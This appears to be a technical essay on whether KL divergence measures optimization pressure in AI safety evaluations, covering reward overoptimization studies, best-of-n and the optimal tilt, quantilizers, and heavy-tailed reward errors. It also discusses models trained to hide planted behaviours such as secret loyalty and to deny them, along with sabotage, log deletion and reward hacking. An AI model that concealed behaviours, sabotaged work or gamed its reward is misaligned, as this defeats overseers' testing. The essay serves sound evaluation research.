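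A commenter gives an example of how the extrapolation could fail. Suppose the target model's usual insult is "buffoon" and the second model's is "numbskull". Mixing in more of the second model makes "numbskull" more likely but not "buffoon". The extrapolation then follows only "numbskull" and puts the target's rate of insults at one in a million, when the true rate is higher. The commenter suggests limiting the infinity-Rényi divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the mixing raises any output's probability. It is never smaller than the KL divergence, so capping it at 10 bits would also cap the KL divergence at 10 bits.

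## Testing whether equal KL means equal pressure

A tester can calculate a KL divergence for best-of-n sampling, a fine-tuned model, a prompt or a steering vector, but 10 nats from one method isn't necessarily equivalent to 10 nats from another. In the experiment that did most to establish KL divergence as a measure of pressure, two methods plotted on the same KL axis behaved differently.

### The experiment behind the yardstick

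Gao and colleagues studied what happens when someone optimizes a language model against an imperfect score. Human judges would have had to label a great many answers, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. Its score, the gold reward, stood for what people want. This model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. The smaller models' scores were the proxy rewards. The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded both rewards.

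The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. One of the test questions was a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it preferred a description of a tornado full of debris, which had a much lower gold reward. Single questions are erratic, and at 30,000 draws the winner was a pothole, with a higher gold reward than the sponge. Averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves are

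$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \ln d).$$

R is the gain in gold reward, α sets how steeply it rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. Both coefficients depend on the method, but under either method β falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger, so a larger proxy allows more optimization before gold reward turns down.

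Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data from up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. The curve extrapolated well when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. Curves of this kind are rarely tested on data collected after they were chosen. The reinforcement learning curve has weaker support. They picked it because other forms fitted and extrapolated worse, and it can't hold for very small KL divergences because its slope at zero is infinite.

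KL divergence worked well as a measure within each method. When the researchers replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier.

### The warning against comparing methods

Equal KL did not have equal effects across methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to degrade it. Gao and colleagues suggest that best-of-n searches close to the original model, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a KL penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

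The different shapes of the curves also rule out a single conversion factor. The table uses invented coefficients, chosen so that both methods peak at the same gold reward. They are α = 0.9 and β = 0.15 for best-of-n, and α = 0.628 and β = 0.225 for reinforcement learning.

| Gain in gold reward | KL for best-of-n | KL for reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.0 nats | 1.8 nats | 1.8 |
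| 1.20 | 4.0 nats | 11.6 nats | 2.9 |
| 1.35 (peak) | 9.0 nats | 36.0 nats | 4.0 |

A tester who measured the ratio at a small gain and applied it at a large gain would be wrong by a factor of two.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why KL can't measure the amount of optimization across methods. Some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward, so they add KL without raising the proxy or gold reward. Other changes are tiny but well aimed, and they alter the model's behaviour a lot while adding little KL.

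The first reason seems to me more damaging for elicitation, because a method can add unlimited irrelevant KL. The minimum KL limits the second problem, however well a tester aims.

They also plotted both methods against the proxy reward, which made them look much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, then reached a higher peak in gold reward. The equivalent in elicitation is a judge model's score, which a tester can compute for any method's outputs. It is a sensible axis for comparing methods on one model with one judge. But judge scores have no fixed unit, and they stay near zero when a search finds nothing, which is when a safety case most needs a measure of how hard the tester pushed.

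### Later laws

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from three methods, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO). These methods train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured quality by the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset, instead of by a gold reward. This win rate again rose and then fell as the KL grew, and the curve fitted it with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

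This doesn't establish that one law covers many methods. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the data don't distinguish the two shapes. Even methods that share a shape can have different coefficients. Under the same constraints, the smallest model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones and performed worse.

The same paper gives an example in which KL increases without improving the training objective. Suppose the data contain one judgement that answer A is better than B and another that B is better than A, while a third answer, C, never appears. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other, so training can reduce both by the same factor and shift that probability to C without changing the loss. If C's probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000, the model's KL divergence from its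 starting point is 9.9 bits.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Let K be the KL budget in nats and M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Their theory assumes that the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under that assumption, no policy with a KL divergence of K can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, and only a share p of those are relevant to any one prompt, so the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1 in 1,000, the two limits are equal at a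 KL divergence of 6.4 nats, and increasing KL further doesn't raise the maximum possible gain.

To test the data term, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward it achieved on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak reward, log M 99.0 per cent, √M 80.3 per cent and M 57.1 per cent. The fits were about as good under exponential tilting, an idealized form of reinforcement learning that multiplies an answer's probability by an exponential function of its proxy reward.

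There are two reasons this doesn't overturn the earlier warning. First, Aouad and colleagues did the tilting runs by reweighting answers that the original model had already written. They didn't train a policy, which they list as future work. Second, the fits compare the methods at their best point for each amount of data, so they don't show that both give the same reward at the same KL. The theory sets an upper limit for every method, and an inefficient one can fall far below it.

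### Methods close to the optimal tilt

For a given KL budget, the policy with the highest average score multiplies each output's original probability by e^{r/λ}, where r is the score, and rescales the results to sum to one. This is the optimal tilt, and a smaller λ makes it stronger. With a yes-or-no score, it reaches a given behaviour rate with the least possible KL.

Best-of-n comes close to this optimum. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) compared win rates against the original model. Best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1), which is at most one percentage point below the best possible rate at the same KL, with the largest gap at n = 2. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two policies converge for long outputs in a simplified model, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model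 Alignment with Memory* extends the analysis to models in which earlier tokens affect later ones. A variant called Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples, comes even closer to the optimum. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), its KL exceeds that of the optimal tilt by at most 0.007 nats.

If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the KL formula gives 5.91 nats. The optimal tilt reaches the same average with 3.24²/2, or 5.25, nats. Best-of-n therefore uses about 12 per cent more KL than necessary here.

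In practice, reinforcement learning achieves much less reward than best-of-n at the same KL. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest reward achievable at each KL value for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. They compared this limit with the results of best-of-n, using up to 10,000 draws, and of two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Best-of-n was on or near the limit at every KL value, while PPO and GRPO were substantially below it. The researchers had searched widely for good PPO and GRPO training settings and reported the best run.

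The calculation rests on a short identity. Under the optimal tilt, the log-ratio of an output's new probability to its old one is r/λ minus a constant. Averaging it over the new policy and again over the old one, and then subtracting, removes the constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \lambda\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)\big].$$

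Monteiro Paes and colleagues say this disproves the older belief that reward grows with the square root of KL. That seems too strong, because when scores are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the identity gives exactly σ√(2KL). Other distributions give other curves, and heavy-tailed scores can depart far from the square root. The square root is also a poor guide for a yes-or-no behaviour. It implies that half of the possible gain takes a quarter of the KL, but raising a rate from 1 in 10,000 to one half takes 5.6 of the 13.3 bits needed for certainty, or 42 per cent.

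These results suggest that equal KL means equal pressure only among methods close to the optimal tilt, and I think that is roughly right. Those methods select or reweight the original model's own answers. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning falls short of the optimum, and nobody seems to have placed steering vectors or searched prompts on the same plot. A tester can rely on KL to compare best-of-n with soft best-of-n, but most comparisons in an evaluation are between methods of different kinds.

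A method's closeness to a tilt also depends on the score used. When a scorer ranks both harmless and harmful answers, best-of-n is nearly optimal for that scorer's ranking but can need twice the minimum KL for the behaviour. Two methods that follow different scorers are close to different tilts, so we can infer little about them from equal KL. Gui and colleagues add that policies with the same KL can differ radically in other respects. In their experiments, trained models differed greatly in answer length, and the measured KL did not reflect this.

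### Forgetting as a test case

Fine-tuned models often lose skills they had before, and this side effect does seem to depend on KL more than on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. But when forgetting was plotted against KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), measured on the new task, the results from both methods fell along one curve. A quadratic in KL explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96 per cent in a small image classifier.

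In the classifier experiment, the model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Supervised training on arbitrary labels moved the classifier far from where it began. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy at the smallest KL. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the target distribution mattered more than the algorithm.

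*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. When it compared two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger KL did not always produce more forgetting. It estimated KL from only 100 examples, which would weaken the correlation somewhat.

This result would be expected if much of a fine-tune's KL comes from changes unrelated to the task. Total KL would then be a poor measure of how much the target behaviour has changed, though a reasonable measure of how much else has. Whether reinforcement learning uses KL efficiently also depends on the method it is compared with, since it used more KL than best-of-n for the same gain but less than supervised fine-tuning.

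A tester who fine-tunes can collect the model's own answers that show the behaviour and train on those. The target is then the reference policy conditioned on the behaviour, which has the lowest KL from the reference of any policy that always shows it. With examples from another source, the model would learn their style as well as the behaviour. Training on the model's own answers may not reach the target, however. Gui and colleagues found that supervised training on best-of-n winners improved their model only marginally, and they needed an objective that also used the losing answers. If the behaviour is rare, the tester may also struggle to collect enough examples.

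### KL efficiency

Since methods waste different amounts of KL, the tester should measure the waste with the KL efficiency, which is the minimum KL needed to reach the observed behaviour rate divided by the measured KL. If a fine-tuned model shows a behaviour in half of its answers and the original showed it once in 10,000, the minimum KL is 3.91 nats. If the measured KL is 40 nats, the efficiency is 3.91/40, or about 10 per cent. The other 36 nats come from changes among the answers that show the behaviour, such as a preference for one way of misbehaving, or among the harmless answers, such as a new tone. Best-of-n with a reliable yes-or-no judge would reach the same rate with an efficiency of 100 per cent. The two results are the same evidence about this behaviour, even though the fine-tune's KL is ten times as large.

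An error in the reference rate has a limited effect. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, the minimum would be 3.36 nats and the efficiency 8.4 per cent. The definition of the behaviour matters more. A fine-tune that always makes the model delete log files may be efficient if the behaviour is defined as deleting log files, but inefficient if it is defined as sabotage in general, because many other kinds of sabotage would also have counted.

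For graded scores, the tester can estimate the minimum KL with the estimator from Monteiro Paes and colleagues. The tester samples answers from the reference policy, gives each a weight proportional to e^{r/λ}, where r is the answer's score, and computes the weighted average score and the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights. Repeating this for many values of λ gives the minimum KL for each average score. The researchers found that a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, though the estimate converges more slowly when λ is small. The number of samples also limits how large a KL the tester can estimate, because weights on n answers can't diverge from equal weights by more than ln n, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 answers.

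If the behaviour never appears, the tester can't calculate KL efficiency because there is no measurable rise in the behaviour's rate. Forty nats of fine-tuning could have pushed the model strongly toward the behaviour without producing it, or could have only changed the model's tone. The tester has to learn the method's usual efficiency from other tests where the rate did rise.

### Calibrating the methods on a planted behaviour

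One way to learn the exchange rate is to run every method on a model that is known to have the behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 suitable versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. The paper measures whether an automated investigator could identify the behaviour and doesn't report KL divergences. Nobody seems to have published such exchange rates.

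The reference policy for the calibration is the model with the planted behaviour, not the Llama model it was made from. The tester fixes the prompts, the sampling settings, the unit of output and the judge, then measures how often the model shows the behaviour without pressure. Ordinary prompts, on which the behaviour is rare, are better than prompts that usually elicit it, because pressure can't raise an already high rate by much.

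The tester then applies each method at several strengths: different numbers of draws, checkpoints from one training run, a range of steering coefficients, or successive prompts from a search. At each strength, the tester measures the behaviour rate and the total KL on the same prompts. If a method changes which requests the model receives, its KL must include the shift in inputs. Plotting the rate against KL gives one curve per method, and plotting the minimum KL for each rate gives another. Any point clearly above the minimum-KL curve means there is a mistake in the measurement.

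The exchange rate between two methods is the ratio of the KL they need to reach the same behaviour rate. The figures below are invented examples for a behaviour with a reference rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Method | KL at a rate of 10% | KL at a rate of 50% | KL efficiency at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5 bits | 4.0 bits | 100% |
| Steering | 2 bits | 10 bits | 40% |
| Fine-tuning | 5 bits | 40 bits | 10% |

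One bit of steering is equivalent to 2.5 bits of fine-tuning at the lower behaviour rate and 4 bits at the higher one. Testers therefore need to report any exchange rate together with the behaviour rate at which they measured it.

Suppose the tester now steers a second model by 10 bits in the same way and sees no sabotage. If this model sabotaged one in 1,000 answers before steering, and responds to steering as the first one did, the rate should have risen to about one half. A few dozen answers without sabotage would then be strong evidence that the original rate was not that high, provided the two models do respond to steering in the same way.

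### When exchange rates fail to transfer

How researchers plant a behaviour in a model affects which tools help investigators find it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. The most successful tool had a second model write many opening passages for the target to continue. Investigators using it identified the behaviour in 83 to 87 per cent of runs on document-trained models, depending on the training against confession. The tool helped only modestly on conversation-trained models, and most of that benefit disappeared with the stronger training against confession. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on document-trained models with the weaker training,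 but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models.

These are success rates for a whole investigation, not behaviour rates at a given KL. Still, if a tool's usefulness depends this much on how a behaviour got into the model, exchange rates probably do too. A behaviour that arose in ordinary training could differ from all the planted ones. A model that has learned to hide a behaviour may also resist some methods more than others, and calibrating on a model without that training would then overstate the pressure the test applied.

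Exchange rates can also fail because the behaviour is rarer in the new model. Raising a rate from 1 in 1,000 to one half multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 999. If the behaviour appears in one in a million of the new model's answers, multiplying its odds by 999 raises the rate to only about 1 in 1,000, which requires a minimum KL of less than a hundredth of a bit. The steering could have worked equally well on both models and used the same 10 bits on each, but a few dozen answers from the second would still have contained no sabotage. A tester can check for this by calibrating on planted behaviours with several reference rates.

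The training recipe also matters, so an exchange rate for "fine-tuning" applies only to one dataset, learning rate and stopping point. The same bad medical advice took about half the KL when researchers penalized changes on other subjects. The examples or judge used to guide the optimization may also contain too little information, in which case more KL stops helping, as Aouad and colleagues found for preference data. Results on model size are mixed. Gao's two policies peaked at almost the same KL, while the small Pythia models moved much further than the large ones and got a worse result.

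The tester can estimate how much this matters by treating one planted model as if its behaviour were unknown. The AuditBench models suit this test because each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two kinds of training against confession. The tester measures exchange rates on three versions, predicts the KL each method will need on the fourth, and compares the prediction with the result. If the predictions are typically wrong by a factor of three, a claim about a new model should carry at least that much uncertainty, and probably more, because a new model will differ from the planted ones in more ways than they differ from each other.

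## How a small KL can allow a large change in behaviour

If a fine-tuned model has a small KL divergence from the tested original, its common behaviours will be roughly as frequent as before, but rare ones can become far more frequent. A divergence of 0.01 nats can raise a behaviour from 30 per cent of answers to 37 per cent at most, but it can raise another from one in a million answers to about 1 in 640. Because a safety case is mostly about rare behaviours, a developer cannot conclude from a small divergence alone that the fine-tuned model needs little further testing.

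### A budget of 1 nat

Suppose a behaviour occurs in one answer in a million, and the developer lets the policy move by up to 1 nat per answer. By the minimum-KL formula, 1 nat is enough to raise the behaviour rate to about 9.5 per cent. The push makes every answer that shows the behaviour about 95,000 times as probable and every other answer 0.905 times as probable. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 11.46 and −0.10, and KL divergence averages them over the modified policy's answers:

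$$0.095 \times 11.46 \;-\; 0.905 \times 0.10 \;\approx\; 1.0 \text{ nats}.$$

The logarithm turns a 95,000-fold increase into 11.46, and the average then gives that number a weight of only 9.5 per cent.

A cap on the probability ratio gives a much stronger guarantee than a cap on KL. If no answer can become more than 10 times as probable as before, the behaviour's total probability can't rise more than tenfold either.

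| Reference rate | Highest rate with a KL budget of 1 nat | Highest rate with a ratio cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 1 in 100 billion |

If the behaviour's starting rate is one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the highest possible rate falls by only a little more than half under the KL budget, but by a factor of a million under the ratio cap.

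A KL budget can still protect against rare behaviours if it is small enough. To keep the rate of a one-in-a-million behaviour below 1 in 10,000, the budget would have to be about 0.00036 nats per answer. Few useful changes to a model are that small. The developer would do better to draw 30,000 answers from the new model and check them for the behaviour. If none showed it, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 1 in 10,000.

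### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a ratio cap into a proposal for safer AI agents. Her "quantilizer" ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share, such as the top 10 per cent. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her result that a quantilizer using the top 10 per cent does, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as the base distribution. With the top 1 per cent, the limit is 100 times.

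A quantilizer that uses the top share q makes each action at most 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution. Expected harm therefore rises by at most the same factor, provided the measure of harm is never negative. This holds even for harms the designer never thought of. For example, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per action under the base distribution has at most a one-in-100,000 chance under a quantilizer that uses the top 10 per cent.

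Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, because it makes no answer more than n times as probable. If a behaviour appears in one in a million of the original model's answers, it appears in at most one in 100,000 best-of-10 answers, whichever scorer is used. Best-of-10 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 1.4 nats, but a fine-tuned model with a divergence of 1.4 nats could show the same behaviour in 13 per cent of its answers.

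The cap limits harm only to the extent that harm is rare under the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* explicitly assumes that any failures people leave out of a reward function are not mistakes they often make themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose an acceptable level of risk. It also cautions that adjusting q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

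Repeated choices also weaken the cap. An agent that takes 50 actions, each from the top 10 per cent, can make a particular sequence up to 10⁵⁰ times as probable. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy, but only for environments with finitely many states.

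### Raising the budget in steps

In an online discussion of how to deploy stronger AI systems, one participant suggested raising the stakes gradually, for example by letting each new policy move slightly further in KL from a policy known to be safe. Another agreed that a gradual approach would be safer than a sudden leap, but doubted that a KL budget would help. The budget might restrain an attacker who changes the policy at random, but not one who optimizes, because changing a small part of the policy could be enough to make it dangerous. There might then be an unsafe policy within a modest KL divergence of every safe one.

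The 1-nat example supports this objection. A random change spreads its KL over every kind of answer, so it will probably leave a one-in-a-million behaviour about as rare as before. Training that rewards the behaviour can use the whole nat to make that behaviour more common.

The proposal is more convincing if developers test the model after every step. If the first nat has raised the behaviour to 9.5 per cent, a test of 100 answers has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing it. This works only if the test includes inputs on which the behaviour has become common, and the average KL can be low even when a trigger missing from the test produces the behaviour.

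The developer also has to keep measuring from the original policy, because comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a large total change. Suppose each step has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the version before it, all used to make the same behaviour more likely. The behaviour's rate rises from one in a million to 0.16 per cent, then 1.0, 2.7 and 5.3 per cent, and it passes one half at the twelfth step. The twelve divergences add up to 0.12 nats, but the final policy's KL divergence from the original is 6.2 nats.

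### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty in reward training can fail completely if the errors in the reward are sometimes extreme. In the paper, the proxy reward is the true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. A heavy-tailed error can make the proxy reward heavy-tailed too, and some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

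Suppose an answer's reward exceeds a threshold t with probability 1/t³ under the original model. A new policy raises this probability to 10/t but keeps the relative probabilities the same among answers above t and among answers below it. The average reward rises by about 15, whatever the threshold.

| Threshold t | Original chance of exceeding it | New chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 nats |
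| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats |

As the threshold rises, the policy has to give extreme answers less often, and the KL falls almost in proportion. With normally distributed rewards, by contrast, a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise the average reward by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

"Catastrophic" here means that a policy earns a very high reward with no more true utility than the original model, not that the model becomes dangerous. If true utility is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps its average near the original value. But the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm, so if a few possible answers would do enormous damage, a tiny KL divergence could greatly increase the expected damage.

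Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true utility without limit. They find the same difference between heavy and light tails, under slightly stronger conditions, when they replace the KL penalty with a rule that accepts only outputs above a reward threshold, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence.

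Their measurements suggest that current reward models are on the safer side. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that Starling scored highly. The best had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model, but it was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme ones may exist.

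Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that such policies exist. Ordinary training might never find one, and they think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing. Bounding the reward also prevents the problem. As *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* notes, if rewards lie between zero and some maximum, a KL divergence of K nats raises the average reward by at most √(K/2) times that maximum. This limit is 1.2 per cent of the maximum at 0.0003 nats and 71 per cent at 1 nat. However, clipping the reward creates another problem when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid huge losses if the clipped reward treated them like moderate ones.

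Light tails aren't enough for safety either. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are not independent, so the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the score is bounded by 1, so tails don't matter, but the 1-nat example still applies.

### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

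*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a small KL divergence from a pretrained language model doesn't keep a policy close to human behaviour, even though pretraining teaches the model to imitate people. Suppose a trusted person never deletes a log file, but an imitator trained on that person does so once in 1,000 actions. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is 0.001 nats, so the imitator is good by the usual standard. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the person.

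Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns situations that the training data never covered. A careful imitator can't determine from the data what a person would do there, so it has to leave some probability for many possibilities. Their idealized imitator gives every computable model of the person a prior weight of 2^−L, where L is the model's program length in bits. Each model has a counterpart that agrees with it until some new event occurs, then switches to a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. If describing the event and the plan takes an extra Δ bits, the switching model has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Data from before the event can't lower this ratio, because the two models make identical predictions until then.

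A policy that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits over its whole lifetime. If Δ is 30 bits, the imitator would follow the plan at least about once in a billion times, and a KL divergence of 30 bits (20.8 nats) would be enough for a policy to always follow it. More training data makes new events harder to describe, but only very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

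The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that no real system can run. It also requires that policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions, and that the optimizer be capable enough to find one. The result matters for safety only if these policies are harmful.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with an agent playing a teacher and the pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B playing its student. The reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded, and each 256-token conversation had a fixed total KL budget. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. It used much of its budget at the start, after which staying silent used little more. With 10 nats, it managed to stay silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the pretrained model's teaching above that of the 20-nat agents in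 88.7 per cent of comparisons, and above that of the 10-nat agents in 84.7 per cent.

Ten nats of KL divergence can turn a behaviour that occurs in one in 22,000 conversations into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would keep answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations. They conclude that the agent had moved further from real teachers than from the model trained to imitate them, but they didn't count such conversations, so this is a guess. They also say the experiment doesn't confirm their theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment does show that an optimizer can use a modest KL budget to make a model consistently show behaviour that it would rarely show by itself.

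Testers measuring elicitation pressure usually use the deployed model as the reference, and how well that model imitates people doesn't affect the calculation. The argument matters when a safety case uses a small KL divergence from a pretrained model as evidence that a system will act as people do. It also casts doubt on reference rates taken from familiar inputs, since the model may assign much more probability to unwanted acts on unfamiliar ones.

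Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it, and the remaining probability goes to requesting human help. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 20, 10 and 0 per cent, the pessimistic imitator never takes it. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its KL divergence from the person, so a budget on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently, and it would sometimes stop to request help.

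### Other ways to measure the distance

A policy that samples at random from the top 10 per cent of the reference policy's answers has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. We can also describe it by its total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any set of answers, by its largest probability ratio, or by its chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

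The table shows what each figure would guarantee about a one-in-a-million behaviour if it were all we knew about the policy.

| Measure | Value for this policy | Highest possible behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.9 | 90% |
| KL divergence | 2.3 nats | 20% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 0.3% |
| Largest probability ratio | 10 | 0.001% |

Total variation distance gives the weakest guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that a finite KL divergence at least keeps impossible outputs impossible, while total variation distance doesn't.

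Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, while KL averages its logarithm, so a 95,000-fold increase counts as 95,000 instead of 11.46. The 1-nat push in the first example has a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000. If the reference rate is a, a push with chi-squared divergence χ² can raise the behaviour rate to at most a + √(χ²a(1 − a)). For a fixed χ² and small a, this limit is roughly proportional to the square root of a.

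The stronger guarantee makes chi-squared divergence harder to estimate and to keep small. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million under the modified policy and one in 10¹⁸ under the reference policy. It adds only about 0.00003 nats to the KL divergence but a million to the chi-squared divergence, and a sample of 10,000 answers would probably not include it. Harmless changes of wording in a long answer also raise chi-squared divergence much more than KL divergence. If they add up to a KL divergence of 10 nats, the chi-squared divergence is at least 22,000. For a behaviour with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, the upper limit on its probability under the modified policy is then at least about 15 per cent.

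The largest ratio of any answer's new probability to its old one, whose logarithm is the infinity-Rényi divergence, gives the best guarantee. Samples give only a lower bound on it, because a rarer answer may have a larger ratio. A developer can cap the ratio by design, as quantilizers and best-of-n do. The developer can also cap each token's ratio, since the whole next-token distribution is visible, but these caps multiply across the answer. To keep a 500-token answer's ratio within 10, no token's probability could rise by more than about 0.5 per cent.

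A chi-squared limit can also support a guarantee about reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes while people drive normally. A policy trained to maximize speed blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could flow. With both gains in standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

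$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2.5 and χ² = 9, the true reward rises by at least 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is instead 9,000, the bound does not guarantee any increase. To use the bound, a developer also needs to know r, and so has to measure the true reward on at least some of the base policy's behaviour.

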